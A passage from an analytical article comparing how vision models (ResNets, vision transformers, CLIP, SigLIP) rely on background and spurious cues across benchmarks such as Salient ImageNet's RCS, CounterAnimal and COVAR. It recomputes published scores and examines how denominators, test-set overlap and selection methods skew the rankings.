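Leaving out 2e gives the ratio (d_in − d_out) / (d_in + d_out), which is 0.5 for both N and P. This version is defensible because the RCS denominator allows for 100% accuracy under noise, which a model that mislabels 8% of clean pictures is unlikely to reach. The last column of the table applies this ratio to the published accuracy drops and is not itself a published result.

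| Model | Clean error | Drop, noise outside core (points) | Drop, noise inside core (points) | Published RCS | Recomputed without clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.8% | 7.8 | 34.6 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Robust ResNet-50 (larger changes) | 18.0% | 5.1 | 25.7 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Swin-S | 6.4% | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| DeiT-B | 4.2% | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 23.4% | 7.3 | 17.7 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
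| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 26.9% | 7.7 | 17.3 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| ViT-T/16 | 38.9% | 24.3 | 49.3 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 12.8% | −4.0 | 4.9 | 0.33 | about 10 |

Swin-S and the robust ResNet-50 both overtake the standard ResNet-50 on the recomputed ratio. Swin-S loses only half a point when noise is added outside the core, so by the original argument for the test it hardly uses the background, but its published RCS is less than half the standard ResNet-50's. The robust ResNet-50 had a low RCS largely because it mislabels more than twice as many clean images as the standard one. Robust networks don't always score higher on the recomputed ratio. A standard ResNet-18 gets 0.69, and its two robust versions get 0.62 and 0.61.

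The CLIP transformers still rank near the bottom on the recomputed ratio, so clean mistakes can't be the only reason for their low rank. Convolutional networks still score higher than transformers, but the gap is smaller, with medians of 0.65 and 0.56 on the recomputed ratio compared with 0.43 and 0.21 on RCS.

ViT-T/16, a very small transformer, changes rank the most, from fourth highest of the 42 models on RCS to last on the recomputed ratio. It loses more accuracy to noise outside the core than any other model. Its RCS is still high because its average accuracy under noise is below one half, so RCS divides the difference between its two accuracies by their sum, which is small.

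The recomputed ratio also has serious faults. EfficientNet-B4 gets about 10 on a scale that should end at 1, because noise outside the core raised its accuracy by four points and cancelled most of the denominator. The ratio is also unstable when both drops are small. If Swin-S had lost 1.35 points to noise outside the core, as the larger Swin-B did, its ratio would be 0.53 rather than 0.81. The ratio is also the same for N and P, although N loses ten times as much accuracy. Showing the clean error and the two drops side by side, as in the table, avoids these problems but doesn't produce a single ranking.

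Ranking models by their accuracy drops can reverse their RCS order. Singla and colleagues also added noise to single spurious features and measured how much accuracy several models lost. In each of 24 of their examples, a ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than a ViT-B/32, although the ResNet's RCS is higher (0.46 against 0.18). The examples are not a random sample, and the ViT tolerates noise better in any region. A zero-shot CLIP model with the same architecture as the ViT lost more accuracy than the ViT in 23 of the 24, which agrees with CLIP's low RCS.

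### Pictures the models had seen before

The clean errors in the table are not comparable across models either. Salient ImageNet-1M's 1,054,221 training images and 226,946 test images add up to 1,281,167, the size of ImageNet's own training set. Singla and colleagues had divided that set in two, so the supervised models had already trained on the test images with the correct labels. In the models pretrained without labels, at least the final layer had learned from ImageNet's labels. Zero-shot CLIP had not trained on those labels, although its captioned training images may have included some of the same photographs.

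Familiarity with the pictures lowers a model's clean error, which raises its RCS. If CLIP ViT-B/16 kept its accuracy drops but had the ResNet-50's clean error, its RCS would be 0.26 instead of 0.14. This difference probably overstates the effect of familiarity, because CLIP might well make more mistakes than the ResNet-50 on pictures that neither had seen.

Familiarity with the pictures may also change how much accuracy drops. A network that has memorised a picture may still get the label right from the part the noise leaves intact, or it may fail once the noise hides the detail it memorised. The published figures don't show which is more common. Repeating the test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures would remove the problem, and the annotating model could make masks for them in the same way.

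The RIVAL10 study also has some overlap, as Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge, because its test pictures come from ImageNet. But they trained a new final layer for every model, including CLIP, on the same labelled pictures. CLIP ViT-B/16 then labelled 99.2% of the test pictures correctly, about the same as a ResNet-50 (99.1%). CLIP training still seemed to lower relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), so neither unfamiliar labels nor misplaced activation maps can fully explain CLIP's poor results under noise.

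### How big a difference has to be

Two networks with the same design and training data can get different scores just because their training started from different random weights. In the Core Risk Minimization experiments, four ordinary training runs of a ResNet-50 had a mean RCS of 0.624, with a spread of ±0.035. If that spread is a standard deviation, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of 0.035 × √2, or about 0.05, so a gap of less than about 0.10 could easily be due to chance.

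This is only a rough guide because it comes from four runs of one set-up. Those networks also averaged 32% accuracy under noise, a level at which RCS uses its other denominator. Larger or differently trained models may vary more or less.

By this criterion, the standard ResNet-50 (0.46) is indistinguishable from the one trained against small changes (0.48), and CLIP ViT-B/16 is indistinguishable from CLIP ViT-B/32. The standard ResNet-50's leads over the version trained against larger changes (0.15) and over CLIP ViT-B/16 (0.32) are too large for random starts to explain. Clean mistakes or familiar pictures could still explain them, and averaging over more training runs would not remove those errors.

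### CounterAnimal and the model that chose its pictures

Tests can use natural photographs instead of masks or noise, but researchers still have to choose the photographs. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of 45 animals from the nature website iNaturalist. They removed unclear pictures and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a single CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on the web dataset LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group (7,174 photographs in total) and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group (5,926). The model correctly labelled 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

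Wang, Lin and colleagues found that every CLIP model in their main comparison lost accuracy on the hard group, and they conclude that models trained on ImageNet are more robust to these cues. Their selection method weakens that comparison, because they used one CLIP model's mistakes to decide which backgrounds counted as hard. That model had the largest drop, 30.2 points. When they averaged 80 differently worded class descriptions instead of using the one from the selection step, its drop shrank to 23.5 points but was still the largest. They wanted a test aimed at CLIP's weaknesses, and they argue that earlier tests favoured CLIP because the pictures were selected partly using ImageNet models. Spurious ImageNet has the same bias because its pictures were also selected that way.

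The drops do seem to reflect real patterns in web data. The researchers used Have I Been Trained, a search tool for training images, to count pictures of each animal on its two backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, although many of the counts are small.

A model's drop also depends on its overall accuracy. The smallest drop in the study, 0.01 points, belongs to a CLIP model that labels 0.02% of the easy pictures correctly and so has almost nothing to lose. It's fairer to compare models that do about equally well on the easy group:

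| CLIP model | Easy accuracy | Drop (points) | ImageNet model | Easy accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 16.5 | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 17.3 |
| ResNet-50×64 (OpenAI) | 80.3% | 13.5 | ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 15.5 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 15.1 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp-1B) | 89.3% | 9.4 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 7.7 |

The ImageNet model has the smaller drop in two of these pairs and the larger drop in the other two. CLIP models trained on LAION data do worse. For example, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B has an easy accuracy of 72.9% and loses 24.2 points, far more than VGG-11. So the claim that CLIP relies more on these backgrounds holds for only some CLIP models, even on pictures chosen to expose that reliance in CLIP.

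The researchers averaged accuracy within each class first, so that common animals would not dominate. If every photograph counts equally instead, accuracy drops by 20.0 points for CLIP's ResNet-50×64 and 20.3 points for the ImageNet ViT-B/32, which reduces CLIP's advantage in that pair from two points to 0.3.

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for changing what a model's internal features represent, still uses CounterAnimal, training on its easy pictures and testing on its hard ones. It describes the two groups as animals in typical and uncommon surroundings, but doesn't mention that a CLIP model's errors helped determine the groups.

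### Why the hard pictures are hard

A drop on CounterAnimal can have causes other than the background. For example, flamingos photographed in the sky differ from those photographed in water in pose as well as surroundings. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to sort the errors by cause in *Concept Regions Matter*.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped the patches of each picture by content, blocked the network's attention to one group at a time, and recorded how much the picture's match to the predicted class name fell. They compared the resulting map of the regions behind each wrong answer with automatic masks of the object and the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they traced only 6.23% of the easy errors and 7.26% of the hard errors to the background. Those errors make up about 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard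 ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

This is good evidence that backgrounds rarely supplied the wrong label, but they could still have contributed to the errors. Suppose a model labels a polar bear on grass as a brown bear. The method counts this as an object error because the evidence for "brown bear" comes from the animal. But if the model would have answered "polar bear" with snow in the background, it still relied on snow to get the right answer. The method tests whether the background was sufficient for the wrong answer, whereas CounterAnimal tests whether accuracy depends on the background.

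Agarwal and colleagues then built a dataset called COVAR. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings. They also made versions in which they shrank, flipped, rotated or cropped the result. They tested 18 models from the CLIP family and Google's similar SigLIP family. The table shows results for four of them on the pictures with new backgrounds. The last column is the overall error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the researchers attribute to the background.

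| Model | Accuracy | Share of errors from background | Background errors, as a share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, 378 pixels (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| SigLIP2 SO/14 | 63.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| SigLIP2 B/32 | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |

As with RCS, a ranking by background errors depends on the denominator. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 has the lowest accuracy of the 18 models, yet background errors make up the smallest share of its errors, partly because it makes so many other mistakes. As a share of all pictures, its background errors rank it 13th, and the ViT-H/14 ranks first. When the objects are smaller, the ViT-B/32 falls to 14th even by share of errors.

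The two SigLIP2 models in the table have high rates of background errors by either count, so their result is harder to dismiss. However, COVAR's images may contain editing damage, and COVAR has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, the control with a new background from the correct class.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Rankings of training methods can also change with the benchmark. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined published results for methods meant to stop models from using spurious cues. Each benchmark scored a method by its model's accuracy on the group of images where that model did worst. The best method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting, was second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Across all the methods, results on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

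Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different scores.
- The benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

To measure how similar two problems are, they trained one network in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on rare groups, which discourages it from using the spurious cue. They then compared how well the two networks predict the labels in the worst group:

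K = log (probability of the correct labels under the reweighted network / probability under the ordinary network)

A high K means that the spurious cue accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the two benchmarks disagree at least partly because a spurious cue is the main difficulty only in Waterbirds. ImageNetBG, from Xiao and colleagues' work on backgrounds, failed all three requirements. An ordinarily trained model's accuracy varied by only 0.65 points between ImageNetBG's groups, which leaves little for any method to improve.

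They advise choosing a method from the benchmark whose K is closest to the task's. In a trial on eight datasets, this gave the best result on five. The gain can be small. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, this approach raised worst-group accuracy from 58.7% to 59.3%.

These results show that two tests of "spurious correlations" can measure different things. For pretrained models, a test with noisy water and a test with an empty bird feeder can differ in the same way. The results concern methods, so they don't show that rankings of pretrained models are equally unstable.

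### Comparisons that hold across tests

| Comparison | RCS | Recomputed without clean errors | Noise with drawn masks (RFS) | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers against convolutional networks | much lower | slightly lower | sometimes lower at weak noise, higher at strong noise | no consistent difference |
| CLIP against ImageNet-trained models | lowest for CLIP transformers | still low | lower | depends on the test and the CLIP model |
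| Robust against standard ResNets | lower only after training against larger changes | mixed | much lower | worse |
| Patches of 32 pixels against 16 pixels | lower | lower | lower | usually worse |

The claim that transformers rely more on spurious cues than convolutional networks does not hold on other tests. On CounterAnimal, an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 loses 10.0 points, compared with 15.4 for a ResNet-50 and 8.1 for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. On Spurious ImageNet, transformers did no worse than convolutional networks.

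CLIP can't be ranked as generally more or less reliant on spurious features than ImageNet models, because its position depends on the kind of reliance. It does badly under noise, even with drawn masks, but its zero-shot versions did better than expected on ImageNet pictures with little of the spurious cue. *From What to How* (2025) tested whether CLIP models can tell pictures of a class from pictures that show only a misleading cue, including 50 cues from Neuhaus and colleagues. CLIP was more robust to these cues than linear classifiers, but it did much worse when a class name had two meanings, such as "crane", or when the picture contained text.

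The finding about robust ResNets has more support. They had the lowest RFS with drawn masks, did badly on photographs of the spurious cue alone, and lost more accuracy than expected when spurious cues were scarce. Their decline in RCS is weaker evidence because much of it comes from mistakes on clean images.

The most consistent result is that vision transformers with larger patches usually do worse on these tests. In all three pairs that Singla and colleagues tested, the model with 32-pixel patches has a lower RCS than the same design with 16-pixel patches, and it stays lower when clean errors are excluded. Moayeri and colleagues found the same with drawn masks. On CounterAnimal, the 32-pixel version has the larger drop in all four pairs of CLIP ViT-B models that share training data, and in both ImageNet pairs. In COVAR, the DataComp-trained ViT-B/32 has a larger share of background errors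 than the ViT-B/16 (23.6% against 14.2%), but in OpenAI's pair the ViT-B/16 has a slightly larger share. One plausible reason is that a larger patch more often contains both the animal and its surroundings, so the network starts with the two already mixed. Models with larger patches are also usually less accurate, which probably accounts for part of their larger drops on natural photographs.
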